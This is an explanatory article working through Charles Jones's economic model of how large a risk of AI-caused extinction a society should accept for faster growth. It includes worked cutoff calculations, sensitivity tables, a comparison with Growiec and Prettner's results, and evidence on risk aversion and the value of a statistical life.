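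As the AI growth rate goes to infinity, the cutoff goes to 100%, and the planner would accept any gamble that left some chance of survival. Jones finds this result unappealing. But the cutoff approaches 100% slowly. Even growth at a continuous rate of 100% a year, which would multiply consumption by 2.7 annually, gives a cutoff of 87.5%.

### What raises and lowers the cutoff

The table below changes one input at a time. In the baseline, v is 6, ordinary growth is 2%, AI growth is 10% and the effective discount rate is 2%.

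| Inputs | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.4% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| v = 3 | 50.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| v = 11 | 25.0% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary growth of 1% | 40.9% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| Ordinary growth of 3% | 31.8% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| AI growth of 5% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| AI growth of 20% | 56.3% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Discount rate of 1% | 50.0% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Discount rate of 5% | 20.0% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
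| Discount rate of 10% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 3.0% |

A higher value of life always lowers the cutoff, because people have more to lose while the gain from growth stays the same. Defensible values of v for Americans range from 3 to 11, and moving from the bottom of that range to the top lowers the cutoff by a factor of about three when γ is 2 or 3. For someone with half of average US consumption, v is 2.5 at γ = 2, and the ceiling is 2/7, or 28.6%, twice that for the average American.

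Higher curvature also always lowers the cutoff. It reduces the bonus from AI growth and increases the share of the available gain that ordinary growth delivers. Moving from γ = 1 to γ = 2 has a larger effect than any other change in the table.

Faster ordinary growth lowers the cutoff because it improves the status quo path and leaves less for AI to add. The effect is largest when γ is above 1. Raising ordinary growth from 1% to 3% reduces the cutoff by more than half at γ = 2, but by less than a quarter in the logarithmic case.

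Faster AI growth always raises the cutoff, but with diminishing returns. At γ = 2, doubling AI growth from 10% to 20% adds only one percentage point. The calculation also assumes that 10% growth continues forever. A century of it would make consumption about 22,000 times higher than today's, which many readers will find hard to believe. If growth instead fell back to 2% after forty years, the cutoff at γ = 2 would stay close to 4.8%, because almost all the gains come in the first few decades, after which people are already near the upper limit of utility. In the logarithmic case, the cutoff would fall from 36.4% to 23.9%, because it depends partly on gains in a distant and extremely rich future.

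A higher effective discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff. For an immediate singularity with γ above 1, Jones shows that it raises the cutoff, because infinite consumption arrives today while the benefits of ordinary growth come later and are discounted. If AI growth is finite, its benefits also come later, and heavy discounting eventually makes them too small to justify much risk. At γ = 2, the cutoff rises until the discount rate reaches about 4.8% and then falls, while in the logarithmic case it falls from the start.

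The choice of γ matters even more as the discount rate approaches zero. In the logarithmic case, the utility gap between the AI path and the status quo path keeps growing, and a planner who hardly discounts gives great weight to the centuries when it is widest. The cutoff rises towards 1 − g0/g_ai, which is 80% with Jones's numbers. When γ is above 1, utility on both paths approaches the same upper limit. AI only gets people there sooner, and the cutoff falls towards zero because that benefit becomes small relative to the value of a long future that is almost equally good on either path.

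## Calculating the published cutoffs and reading the headlines

Jones's working paper gives six cutoffs for an AI that leaves ordinary death rates unchanged. Anyone can reproduce them with a calculator, which is worth doing because some of the other figures attributed to him come from a different model.

### One cutoff worked in full

The cutoff for γ = 2 and AI growth of 10% uses a value of life v of 6, an effective discount rate of 2% and ordinary growth of 2%. Today's consumption and the population are both set to 1.

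1. The life constant is ū = v + 1/(γ−1) = 6 + 1 = 7, which is the most utility a year can give.
2. A future spent entirely at that limit would be worth 7/0.02 = 350.
3. Both paths fall short of 350 because consumption is finite. The shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 on the status quo path and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with AI.
4. Welfare is therefore U0 = 350 − 25 = 325 without AI and U_ai = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 with it.
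5. The cutoff is δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Trying a risk on either side confirms the answer. At an extinction risk of 4%, the gamble is worth 0.96 × 341.7 = 328, more than the 325 the society already has, so the society accepts it. At 6%, the gamble is worth only 321, so the society refuses.

Dividing the totals by 6, the utility of one year at today's consumption, converts them into present-day years. The status quo path is worth about 54 of these years to each person, and the AI future about 57. Growth of 10% a year forever adds the equivalent of less than three years of ordinary American life, and society would risk losing the 54 years to gain them.

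### The six published results

The same steps give the rest of Jones's results. He publishes only the cutoffs, so the welfare totals in the table are calculated from his formula.

| γ | Welfare without AI | Welfare with 10% growth | Cutoff | Welfare with a singularity | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 349.5 | 538.1 | 35.0% | 5,300 | 93.4% |
| 2 | 325.0 | 341.7 | 4.9% | 350 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 316.7 | 322.7 | 1.9% | 325 | 2.6% |

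All six match the figures in the working paper to the last digit. Using γ = 1.01 in place of exactly logarithmic utility hardly changes the cutoff for 10% growth, but it changes the cutoff for a singularity considerably. The singularity cutoff is 93.4% at γ = 1.01, 99.3% at γ = 1.001, and 100% with exactly logarithmic utility. The 93.4% is therefore a by-product of the approximation, not the risk that logarithmic utility would justify.

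The decimals carry little information about the world, but they help identify which calculation a quoted figure came from. Jones rounds v from 6.25 to 6, and without the rounding the 4.9% becomes 4.7%. He also treats growth as continuous, and compounding the 10% and 2% annually would give 4.8%.

### Changing AI growth and the value of life

Readers are most likely to dispute two inputs, AI growth and the value of life. The table varies them one at a time and keeps γ at 2.

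| Input changed | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 − 25 = 325 | 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI growth of 4% | 350 − 25 = 325 | 350 − 16.7 = 333.3 | 2.5% |
| AI growth of 30% | 350 − 25 = 325 | 350 − 3.1 = 346.9 | 6.3% |
| v = 3 | 200 − 25 = 175 | 200 − 8.3 = 191.7 | 8.7% |
| v = 12 | 650 − 25 = 625 | 650 − 8.3 = 641.7 | 2.6% |

An AI that doubled growth from 2% to 4% would justify about half the risk that 10% growth does. Someone who thinks 10% growth is impossible therefore has reason to set a lower cutoff, but not one close to zero. Assuming 30% growth instead of 10% doesn't raise the cutoff much.

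Doubling v nearly halves the cutoff, because the gain from AI is 16.7 regardless of v. A v of 12 corresponds to a VSL of about $19 million, given Jones's figures for consumption and remaining years of life.

Across the values in the table, the cutoff ranges from 1.3% (4% growth and v = 12) to 11.1% (30% growth and v = 3). The 35% cutoff that goes with almost logarithmic utility is far above this range, so if one person quotes 5% and another quotes 35%, they nearly always disagree about γ.

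### Where "one in three" comes from

Another figure attached to Jones's work is a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. It appears in the introduction to the working paper and in an earlier draft dated September 2023. It comes from the running-time model, in which society chooses how many years to use the AI, not from the one-shot gamble.

In the running-time model, Jones assumes 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk for each year of AI use. Society should stop using AI when v reaches 10, the ratio of growth to risk. With logarithmic utility, v is 6 plus the logarithm of consumption, so the logarithm has to rise by 4, which means consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year, compounded continuously, this takes 40 years. (Compounding annually over the same period gives a factor of about 45.) The chance of surviving 40 years of use is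 e^(−0.01 × 40) = 67%, so the chance of extinction is 33%.

SIEPR's article attributes the 33% figure to the right model, but it quotes Jones as saying that people with these preferences are "willing to take" the risk, which wrongly suggests that 33% is the most they would accept. The upper limit is 40%, because a 55-fold rise in consumption lifts utility from 6 to 10, and the planner would accept any chance of survival above 60% to get it. The planner takes only a 33% risk because, at the assumed 1% a year, achieving that rise requires no more risk than that.

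The figure also depends on the assumed annual risk. If that were 0.5%, the planner would run the AI for 140 years and face a total risk of 50%. A lower annual risk leads this planner to accept a higher total risk, because each year of growth is less dangerous and the planner therefore runs the AI for many more years.

The two models happen to give similar numbers at an annual risk of 1%, so they are easy to mix up. The table shows both models' numbers for each value of γ.

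| γ | Rise in consumption chosen in the running-time model | Total risk run to get it | Highest acceptable risk for that rise | Cutoff in the one-shot gamble, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 33% | 40% | 35.0% (γ = 1.01) |
| 2 | 57% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 1.9% |

At γ = 2, the planner in the running-time model uses the AI for four and a half years and stops with consumption 57% higher. The 4.9% in the last column is the maximum acceptable risk for a much larger gain, 10% growth forever, but the society in that one-shot gamble would still have 2% growth if it refused. In the running-time model, a society that never uses the AI stays at today's consumption permanently. These two differences push the acceptable risk in opposite directions and roughly cancel, though the theory doesn't require them to.

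The sources make it easy to confuse the two models. The working paper's introduction says that with log utility "the models" are remarkably unconcerned with extinction, then gives the one-in-three figure without saying which model it comes from. The Markus' Academy summary says that in both models the planner chooses whether to use AI, but in the running-time model the planner chooses how long to use it.

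### Quotations and versions that disagree

Jones has also given a lower figure for γ = 2 than the 4.9% in his working paper. In SIEPR's article, which first appeared in May 2024, he says that halving death rates raises the acceptable risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more". Only the one-shot gamble includes halved death rates, so the starting point should be that model's 4.9%. He may have dropped the decimal in conversation, or he may have been thinking of the 4% that his working paper reports for γ = 2 in the running-time model.

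Jones's slides from August 2025 are harder to reconcile with the working paper. He describes a single small chance that AI kills everyone, with 10% growth otherwise, which is clearly the one-shot gamble. He then reports that a planner with log utility would take a 33% risk, and that the cutoff falls to "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. The working paper gives 35.0% for the near-logarithmic case, 4.9% for γ = 2 and 1.9% for γ = 3, so only its γ = 3 figure matches the slides.

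The difference between 4.9% and 2% is too large to be due to rounding. The working paper's formula gives a cutoff of 2% at γ = 2 only if the effective discount rate is lowered from 2% to about 0.45%, or v is raised from 6 to about 16. A revised calibration could do this, and Jones did revise the paper. A Stanford version dates from April 2024, and a later version discounts future generations separately. But it is just as possible that the slide summarizes two results in one line and gives only the lower one.

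The journal article by Jones could settle the matter, but its abstract contains no numbers and its full text is open only to subscribers and members of the American Economic Association. Some of the discussion carried over from the working paper, since *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes a sentence about diminishing returns from page 587 of the journal version that matches the working paper word for word. However, that sentence doesn't include a cutoff. It is therefore safest to attribute the 4.9% figure to the November 2023 working paper and to state γ and the growth rate with it.

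The summary of Jones's paper for non-economists extends his model to decisions about pausing AI. In August 2025, its author added a note that an error in the code behind the table of best pauses had made it settle on a local optimum instead of the global one. He left the table unchanged but linked to corrected code, which finds that some pauses are worthwhile after all. The corrected code is therefore a better source for these numbers than the table.

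### Why Growiec and Prettner get one in 100,000

The largest discrepancy is with *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner. They ask nearly the same question as Jones and also assume that extinction has a utility of zero. In their framework, very fast growth requires an AI that takes over the important decisions, because human decision-making would otherwise slow the economy. The danger is that such an AI may have the wrong goals.

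At γ = 2, the highest immediate extinction risk their planner would accept ranges from about 0.14 to 1.34 in 100,000, depending on the growth rate and the discount rate. Most of these cutoffs are below one in 100,000. Jones's cutoff for the same γ is thousands of times higher.

The difference comes from the utility function. Growiec and Prettner use

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ),

which equals zero when C is 1. They interpret 1 as the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, so that life at that minimum is worth exactly as much as death. Jones chooses his life constant to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner's constant follows from where they put the minimum, and no evidence about the value of life enters the calculation.

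Putting their function into the definition of v gives

v = (C0^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1),

where C0 is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum. Their published cutoffs imply that C0 is about 47,000. This is roughly the size of annual consumption per person in US dollars, and if the units are dollars, the survival minimum is one dollar a year. At γ = 2, v is then also about 47,000. One year of an average American's life would be worth 47,000 years of consumption, or around $2 billion, compared with $250,000 in Jones's calibration.

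The table moves from Jones's cutoff to theirs one assumption at a time, with γ at 2 and AI growth at 10%. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable immediate risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's gamble | 4.9% |
| Ordinary growth of 1.75% instead of 2% | 5.4% |
| Discount rate of 3% instead of 2% | 5.9% |
| v of 47,000 instead of 6 | 0.00085% |
| A further 0.003% risk of extinction after 50 years | 0.00018% |

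The changes to growth and discounting raise the cutoff slightly. Changing the value of life then reduces it by a factor of about 7,000. The last row is for a scenario in which the AI starts out with good goals but may fail to correct them later. A risk of 0.003% is tiny, but the maximum acceptable risk is so low that 0.003% is most of it.

In Jones's calculation, the value of life, v, stays at 6 when risk aversion, γ, changes. In Growiec and Prettner's, a higher γ also raises v, from about 11 at γ = 1 to 432 at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 at γ = 2. With 10% growth and a 3% discount rate, their cutoff falls from 19.5% at γ = 1 to 0.00085% at γ = 2. If v had stayed at 11, the cutoff would have fallen only to 3.5%. Most of the apparent effect of risk aversion therefore comes from the increase in v.

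The preferred case in the April 2026 revision is less extreme. It uses γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI growth of 30%, and implies that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28%. With v = 6 and the other inputs unchanged, the cutoff would be about 16%. The 0.28% is a probability given that the AI takes over, so a limit on the overall chance of extinction this century would also have to allow for the possibility that no such AI arrives.

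Measuring consumption against a survival minimum is defensible because it avoids taking a value of life from wage studies, which involve small risks, and using it to judge a huge one. But the minimum has to be realistic. Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people survive. If C0 were 50, v would be 49 at γ = 2, and the cutoff for 10% growth would be about 0.8%. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, v would be 12 and the cutoff 8.8%, about thirty times the figure they report.

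Their main conclusion, that society spends far too little on making AI safe, is less affected by this problem. They calculate the planner's willingness to pay for safety with γ = 1, where v is about 11, at the upper end of the defensible range for Americans. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, that planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. One can dispute that figure for other reasons, but it does not depend on a year of life being worth billions.

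Growiec and Prettner also report limits for dangers that come later, which are not cutoffs for a one-shot gamble. In their preferred case, the planner would accept a risk of up to 1.2% if extinction came fifty years after the takeover. This is over four times the limit for immediate extinction because, at a 3% discount rate, the years after the fiftieth carry only 22% of the future's total weight. They find that the planner should never accept the AI if the extinction risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption.

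### Errors to check for

Most mistakes in the calculation produce a number that looks reasonable. The table starts from the case of γ = 2 and 10% growth, where the correct answer is 4.9%.

| Error | Resulting cutoff |
|---|---|
| Setting ū to 6, when it is v that equals 6 | 5.7% |
| Discounting at 1%, by forgetting to add the death rate | 3.5% |
| Leaving out ū | −200% |

Leaving out the life constant ū gives an impossible answer here, because both welfare totals become negative. With logarithmic utility, the mistake is harder to notice. If today's consumption is set to 1, its logarithm is 0, and the formula without ū gives a cutoff of 80%, which a reader might believe. Entering consumption in dollars, as 40,000, gives 26%, and entering it in thousands of dollars, as 40, gives 46%. A correct calculation gives the same answer in any unit, so changing the unit is a quick test for a missing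 or badly chosen constant.

Confusing probabilities with percentages changes the result by a factor of 100. The revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* makes this mistake. Its discussion gives the preferred cutoff as 0.28%, but a line near one of the tables gives 0.0028%. The table contains the probability 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

Comparing cutoffs from different models can also mislead. The one-in-three figure comes from the running-time model, so the effect of a higher γ is clear only when it is compared with that model's 4.4%, not the gamble's 4.9%. The 25% to 30% figures assume that AI also lengthens lives, so they aren't comparable with cutoffs that assume unchanged death rates.

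The most serious error is to treat an annual risk as a one-time risk. An extinction risk of 1% a year reaches the one-time cutoff of 4.9% after only five years. If the danger continued forever and nobody could stop the AI, the annual risk would work like an increase in the discount rate. At 0.1% a year, welfare with AI would be 7/0.021 − 1/0.121 = 325.1, almost exactly the 325 of the status quo path. The planner who accepts a one-time risk of 4.9% would therefore accept a permanent risk of only about 0.1% a year.

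## Choosing how fast extra consumption loses value

If AI's only benefit is higher consumption, the cutoff depends more on the curvature, γ, than on any other input. Raising γ from 1 to 3 lowers the cutoff by a factor of 19, while varying the value of life across its whole defensible range changes it only about threefold at γ = 2. The table varies only γ and keeps Jones's other inputs.

| γ | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, immediate singularity |
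|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 26.0% | 56.8% |
| 1.25 | 17.3% | 32.0% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Most of the fall in the cutoff comes when γ is just above 1. With 10% growth, the cutoff drops by 26 percentage points between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5, and by only five more between 1.5 and 2. At γ = 1, the later gains from AI shrink only because the planner discounts them at 2% a year. Each 0.1 added to γ shrinks them by about another 1% a year, because consumption is growing at 10%. Raising γ from 1 to 1.1 therefore increases the combined rate by half, from 2% to 3%, while raising it from 2 to 2.1 increases the rate only from 12% to 13%. Rounding an estimate of γ from 1.3 down to 1 would more than double the acceptable risk, from 15% to 36%.

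### Whether utility has a limit

When γ is at or below 1, utility has no upper limit, and a planner would take almost any risk for infinite consumption. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that a large economics literature focuses on γ above 1.

His remark is a judgement about a conclusion rather than a measurement of anyone's preferences, but it can still count as evidence of a kind. If someone who ranks gambles by expected utility would refuse a 50% risk of death no matter how much money came with survival, then no amount of consumption can make a year of life more than twice as good for them as it is now. In the version without growth, the maximum acceptable risk can't exceed 1/(1 + 6(γ−1)), so refusing a 50% risk implies a γ of at least 1.17, refusing 20% implies at least 1.67, and refusing 10% implies at least 2.5.

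Answers to such questions are weak evidence, because nobody has faced the choice or has a clear idea of what infinite consumption would be like. They also don't support γ = 2 in particular. Someone who objects only to the 100% cutoff can avoid it by choosing γ = 1.1, which still allows a 26% risk for 10% growth.

A defender of logarithmic utility can reply that nobody will ever offer infinite consumption, and that the logarithmic planner is less reckless when the prize is finite. Without growth, and with v at 6, this planner would accept a 50% risk only if consumption rose about 400-fold. A 90% risk would require a rise of about 3 × 10²³-fold, which no economy could deliver. But this reply doesn't answer readers who already find 36.4% too much to risk for 10% growth.

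A limit on utility also has a strange consequence, which is that even at γ = 2, a year of life in the richest imaginable future would be at most a sixth better than an average American's year today. Anyone who expects the future to be much better than that has a reason to doubt that γ is so high. Since intuitions about extreme cases conflict, economists look to ordinary choices for evidence.

### What ordinary choices reveal

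One way to estimate γ is to measure how working hours respond to wages and to other income. When a worker's wage doubles, an hour of work earns twice as many dollars, but each dollar is worth less to the worker, who is now richer. If γ is 1, these effects cancel and the worker keeps the same hours, provided that wages are the only income and that consumption doesn't change how unpleasant work is. If γ is above 1, the worker chooses fewer hours.

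Insurance premiums show directly how much people will give up to avoid uncertainty, and the extra return investors require to hold shares instead of safe bonds shows it indirectly. Someone whose consumption is equally likely to be 10% higher or 10% lower would give up 0.5% of consumption to remove the uncertainty if γ is 1, 1% if γ is 2, and 2.4% if γ is 5.

Saving shows how willing people are to let consumption vary over time. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, people with γ = 1 save enough to make their consumption grow one point a year faster. With γ = 3, their consumption grows only a third of a point faster, because extra consumption later is worth less to them.

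Estimates of risk aversion vary widely. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, cite Barseghyan and colleagues for estimates with minimum values around 1 and many above 5. A meta-analysis by Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, explains part of the spread. It combines 1,021 estimates from 92 studies, all of which infer preferences from how people spread consumption over time and across investments, and use separate numbers for attitudes to risk and to timing. The average estimate of risk aversion is 23 and the median is 3.8.

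Elminejad and colleagues argue that publication bias is a large part of why these estimates are so high. Researchers and journals tend to leave out results that are statistically insignificant or have the wrong sign, so an imprecise study is more likely to be published if its estimate is large. After correcting for this, they find a mean of about 1 in economics research and between 2 and 7 in finance research. Studies of people who own shares find lower values than other studies. The journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), uses the same 1,021 estimates.

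The meta-analysis also weakens Jones's appeal to what economists usually assume, because modellers' habit of choosing high values of risk aversion is poor evidence that people are that risk-averse. Elminejad and colleagues gathered 446 values that modellers had chosen for their calculations. The most common was 10, and many modellers simply cited a 1985 paper that called 10 a reasonable upper bound. At γ = 10, the cutoff for 10% growth would be about one in 700.

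Elminejad and colleagues do not take the corrected mean of 1 as support for logarithmic utility and its 36.4% cutoff, because logarithmic utility also requires people to respond strongly to interest rates when they save. An earlier meta-analysis by Havranek found a response of about one-third, which corresponds to γ = 3 and a cutoff of 1.9%. The cutoff based on evidence about risk is therefore 19 times as high as the one based on evidence about saving.

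### A test using the value of a statistical life

Jones's model also predicts how the VSL should change with income, which provides a check on γ. In the model, the dollar value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c). Suppose consumption rises by 1%. The utility of being alive, u(c), then rises by 1/v per cent, because v = u(c)/(u′(c) × c). Marginal utility, u′(c), falls by γ per cent, because it equals c^(−γ). The value of a year of life therefore rises by

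γ + 1/v per cent.

If consumption rises in proportion to income and people's remaining years of life don't change, this is also the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. When v is 6, the elasticity should be about 1.2 if γ is 1, 1.7 if γ is 1.5, 2.2 if γ is 2 and 3.2 if γ is 3. Doubling an average American's consumption would multiply the dollar value of a year of life by 2.2 if γ is 1 and by 4.3 if γ is 2.

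Because 1/v is positive, the elasticity must be larger than γ, so a reliable measurement would put an upper limit on γ. Most comparisons between countries give an elasticity of about 1. The OECD assembled 3,870 estimates of the VSL from 276 studies in 49 countries for *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, and its main estimates of the elasticity are between 1.0 and 1.1. Viscusi and Masterman's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) uses wage studies and estimates 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Their *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2018) uses surveys and estimates about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (2002), a review of wage studies in ten countries, found 0.5 to 0.6.

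Higher figures come from studies that follow one population over time or separate workers by pay. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, report that Costa and Kahn's preferred estimates for the United States between 1940 and 1980 are 1.5 to 1.7. They also report that Kniesner and colleagues found an elasticity of 2.24 near the bottom of the American wage distribution, 1.23 near the top and 1.44 on average. If income explains the whole difference between Mexican and American VSLs, the elasticity is 1.4 to 2.0. Surveys in Chengdu, China, in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3.0.

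The table converts these elasticities into values of γ by subtracting 1/6, and gives Jones's cutoff for each.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Implied γ | Cutoff, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wage studies | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 | 100% |
| Comparison of 49 countries | 1.0–1.1 | 0.8–0.9 | 48–80% |
| US workers at different wages, average | 1.44 | 1.3 | 16% |
| Mexico and the United States | 1.4–2.0 | 1.2–1.8 | 6–18% |
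| United States, 1940–1980 | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 | 10–14% |
| Chengdu, 2005–2016 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2% |

The 100% appears because, when γ is below 0.8, 10% growth forever has infinite value to a planner who discounts at 2%. For people poorer than Americans, v is probably below 6, so their implied γ should be somewhat lower than the table shows.

Taken at face value, most of this evidence is inconsistent with γ = 2, and much of it even with γ = 1. VSL levels in poorer countries also fit lower values of γ better. Hammitt and Robinson find that the VSL in middle-income countries is mostly 60 to 200 times mean annual earnings. For someone with a quarter of average US consumption and 40 years left to live, Jones's formula gives a VSL of 185 years of consumption at γ = 1, 80 at γ = 1.5 and 30 at γ = 2.

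### Why the elasticities may mislead

Measurements over time can exaggerate the effect of income on the VSL. In Taiwan, the estimated VSL rose fivefold between 1982 and 1997, while household earnings rose by 60% and GDP per person by a factor of about 2.5. Attributing the whole increase to income gives an elasticity between 2 and 5. But a wage study infers workers' VSL from the jobs they choose, and that choice depends on their income and on which jobs are available. When Hammitt and colleagues allowed for this, the elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91. They warn that Costa and Kahn's American figures have the same weakness. People may also have become more concerned about safety for reasons unrelated to income, which would raise the estimates from China.

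Comparisons at a single date can err in the other direction. Surveys measure income imperfectly, and one year's income may differ from what a person normally earns. Both problems tend to weaken the measured link between income and the VSL. Data that follow a country over time could help, but the OECD's estimate of the elasticity from changes within countries had a confidence interval of −1.5 to 4.8, too wide to exclude any value of γ in the table.

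The prediction may also fail because Jones's model leaves out work. Evans and Smith showed that the elasticity can be lower than γ if people can change how much they work, or if consumption and work affect each other's value. A low elasticity could therefore mean that the utility function is too simple rather than that γ is low.

A single elasticity cannot hold across very large differences in income. Hammitt and Robinson start from an American with an income of $46,000 and a VSL of $6.3 million, who would pay 1.4% of a year's income to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. With an elasticity of 0.5, someone living on $1,900 would pay 7%, which is hard to believe of a person who struggles to buy food. With an elasticity of 2, that person's VSL would be $10,700, or less than six years' income. In economic theory, VSL should exceed a person's future consumption, but this figure would probably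 be lower.

These problems make the test too weak to settle the value of γ, but it is still some evidence for a lower value. Evidence about saving supports 2 or 3, while the VSL evidence, which measures the trade between money and survival directly, mostly supports 1.5 or less. A planner who gives weight to both has no good reason to treat 2 as the cautious middle of the range. At γ = 1.5, the cutoff is 10.3%, about twice Jones's figure for γ = 2.

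### One number with several jobs

The evidence conflicts partly because γ describes three separate things at once: how people feel about uncertain consumption, how they feel about consumption that varies over time, and how good life could ever become. People might dislike financial risk but be happy to see their consumption grow quickly, and neither attitude determines how good life would be at a hundred times today's consumption.

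In the AI gamble, survivors know how their consumption will grow, so the planner doesn't have to evaluate uncertain consumption, only how much better a fast-growing path is than a slow-growing one. This is an argument for a higher γ, because evidence from saving is closer to that question than evidence from insurance. However, most savers choose between consumption levels that differ by a few per cent, while those in the AI gamble differ by a factor of 55.

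Using a separate parameter for the attitude to risk changes the cutoff only slightly if the model still has to match the observed value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose the planner maximises the expected square root of total welfare, which is a more cautious rule. At γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.5% if v, the underlying value of life, stays at 6. But ordinary people with the same attitude would pay twice as much for safety as that value implies, so v has to fall to 3 to match the observed VSL. The cutoff then rises to 4.4%. The VSL already reflects how people feel about the risk of death, so counting that attitude again would make the planner too cautious.

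Separating the upper limit on utility from γ matters much more. If γ were 2 until consumption had doubled and 1 after that, people would behave the same today, but utility would have no upper limit. In the version without growth, the cutoff would be 17.9% instead of 13.0% for a tenfold rise in consumption, and 29.0% instead of 14.2% for a hundredfold rise. The figures from Kniesner and colleagues are a slight reason to take this possibility seriously. An elasticity of 1.23 among highly paid workers would put their γ below 1.23. With a constant γ of 2, the elasticity should fall only from about 2.4 at half of average consumption to 2.1 at twice the average.

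New kinds of goods could make extra consumption lose value more slowly, as though γ had fallen. A person who can buy only more of what shops already sell may soon run out of worthwhile purchases. If AI led to things that nobody can buy today, extra money would stay useful for longer. Philip Trammell's objection that new products could raise the life constant ū is a version of the same idea. New goods have also appeared throughout the periods that economists study, so they may have raised the value of being alive and with it the VSL. Part of the high elasticity in long-run studies could then reflect better goods instead of a high γ.

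### Rich and poor, cautious and bold

Even if everyone had the same γ, they would not accept the same risk. The table gives the cutoff for people at different levels of consumption, assuming each person's consumption would grow at 2% without AI and 10% with it.

| Consumption relative to the US average | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-quarter | 41.6% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| One-half | 38.8% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
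| Average | 36.4% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Twice | 34.2% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Ten times | 30.1% | 3.1% | 0.5% |

Poorer people accept more risk because they gain more wellbeing from growth and, in the model, have less to lose. At γ = 1, income makes only a modest difference. At γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption would accept twenty times the risk that someone with ten times the average would. The figures for the poor depend on the doubtful values of life that Jones's formula gives at low consumption, and on the assumption that the gains from AI would reach poor people at the same rate as everyone else.

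Using one average person hides these differences. Suppose half of a society consumes 50% of the average and the other half consumes 150%. At γ = 2, the poorer group would accept a risk of up to 10.0% and the richer group up to 3.2%. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept up to 6.6%, compared with 4.9% if everyone consumed the average, because the poorer group gains more from growth.

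People with the same income can also disagree because they have different values of γ. A low γ means that more consumption still matters to someone who is already rich, not that they enjoy danger or value life less. SIEPR quotes Jones as saying that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person, and so "more willing to take these gambles". In slides from July 2025, Jones also asks whether this is true, next to his result for logarithmic utility.

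Wealth should make such entrepreneurs more cautious, but at γ = 1 it does so only slightly. Someone who consumes a thousand times the US average would still accept a 22% risk of extinction for 10% growth. At γ = 2, the same person would refuse any risk above about one in 21,000. Jones has not measured entrepreneurs' γ, and the finding that shareholders are less risk-averse than other people supports his suggestion only indirectly. An entrepreneur could also easily be willing to risk money on a company without being willing to risk everyone's life.

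## Counting longer lives and future people

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also find cures for cancer and heart disease. Jones allows for this by letting AI lower the ordinary death rate. When γ is 2 or 3, lower death rates raise the acceptable risk much more than infinite consumption does. How much they raise it depends on how heavily the planner discounts the future and whose lives the planner counts.

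### Halving the death rate

In Jones's baseline, everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year regardless of age, so life expectancy is 100 years. He then supposes that AI cuts the death rate to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The death rate is part of the effective discount rate, so the discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5% on the AI path and stays at 2% on the status quo path.

With γ = 2 and 10% growth, welfare without AI is still 325. Welfare with AI becomes

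U_ai = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0,

and the cutoff is 1 − 325/458.0 = 29.0%. The table gives all of Jones's results for both death rates.

| γ | 10% growth, deaths unchanged | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity, deaths unchanged | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

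When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives account for most of the acceptable risk. An AI that halved the death rate but left growth at 2% would have a cutoff of 25.8% at γ = 2 and 25.4% at γ = 3. If consumption did not grow on either path, wellbeing per year would cancel out, and the cutoff would be 1 − 0.015/0.02 = 25% for any γ and any value of life.

Apart from discounting, extra years of life don't lose value in this model as extra consumption does. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since one adds years of life and the other takes them away. The cutoff therefore depends much less on the estimate of v when AI lowers the death rate. At γ = 2, raising v from 3 to 11 lowers the cutoff from 32% to 27% if AI halves the death rate, but from 8.7% to 2.8% if the rate is unchanged.

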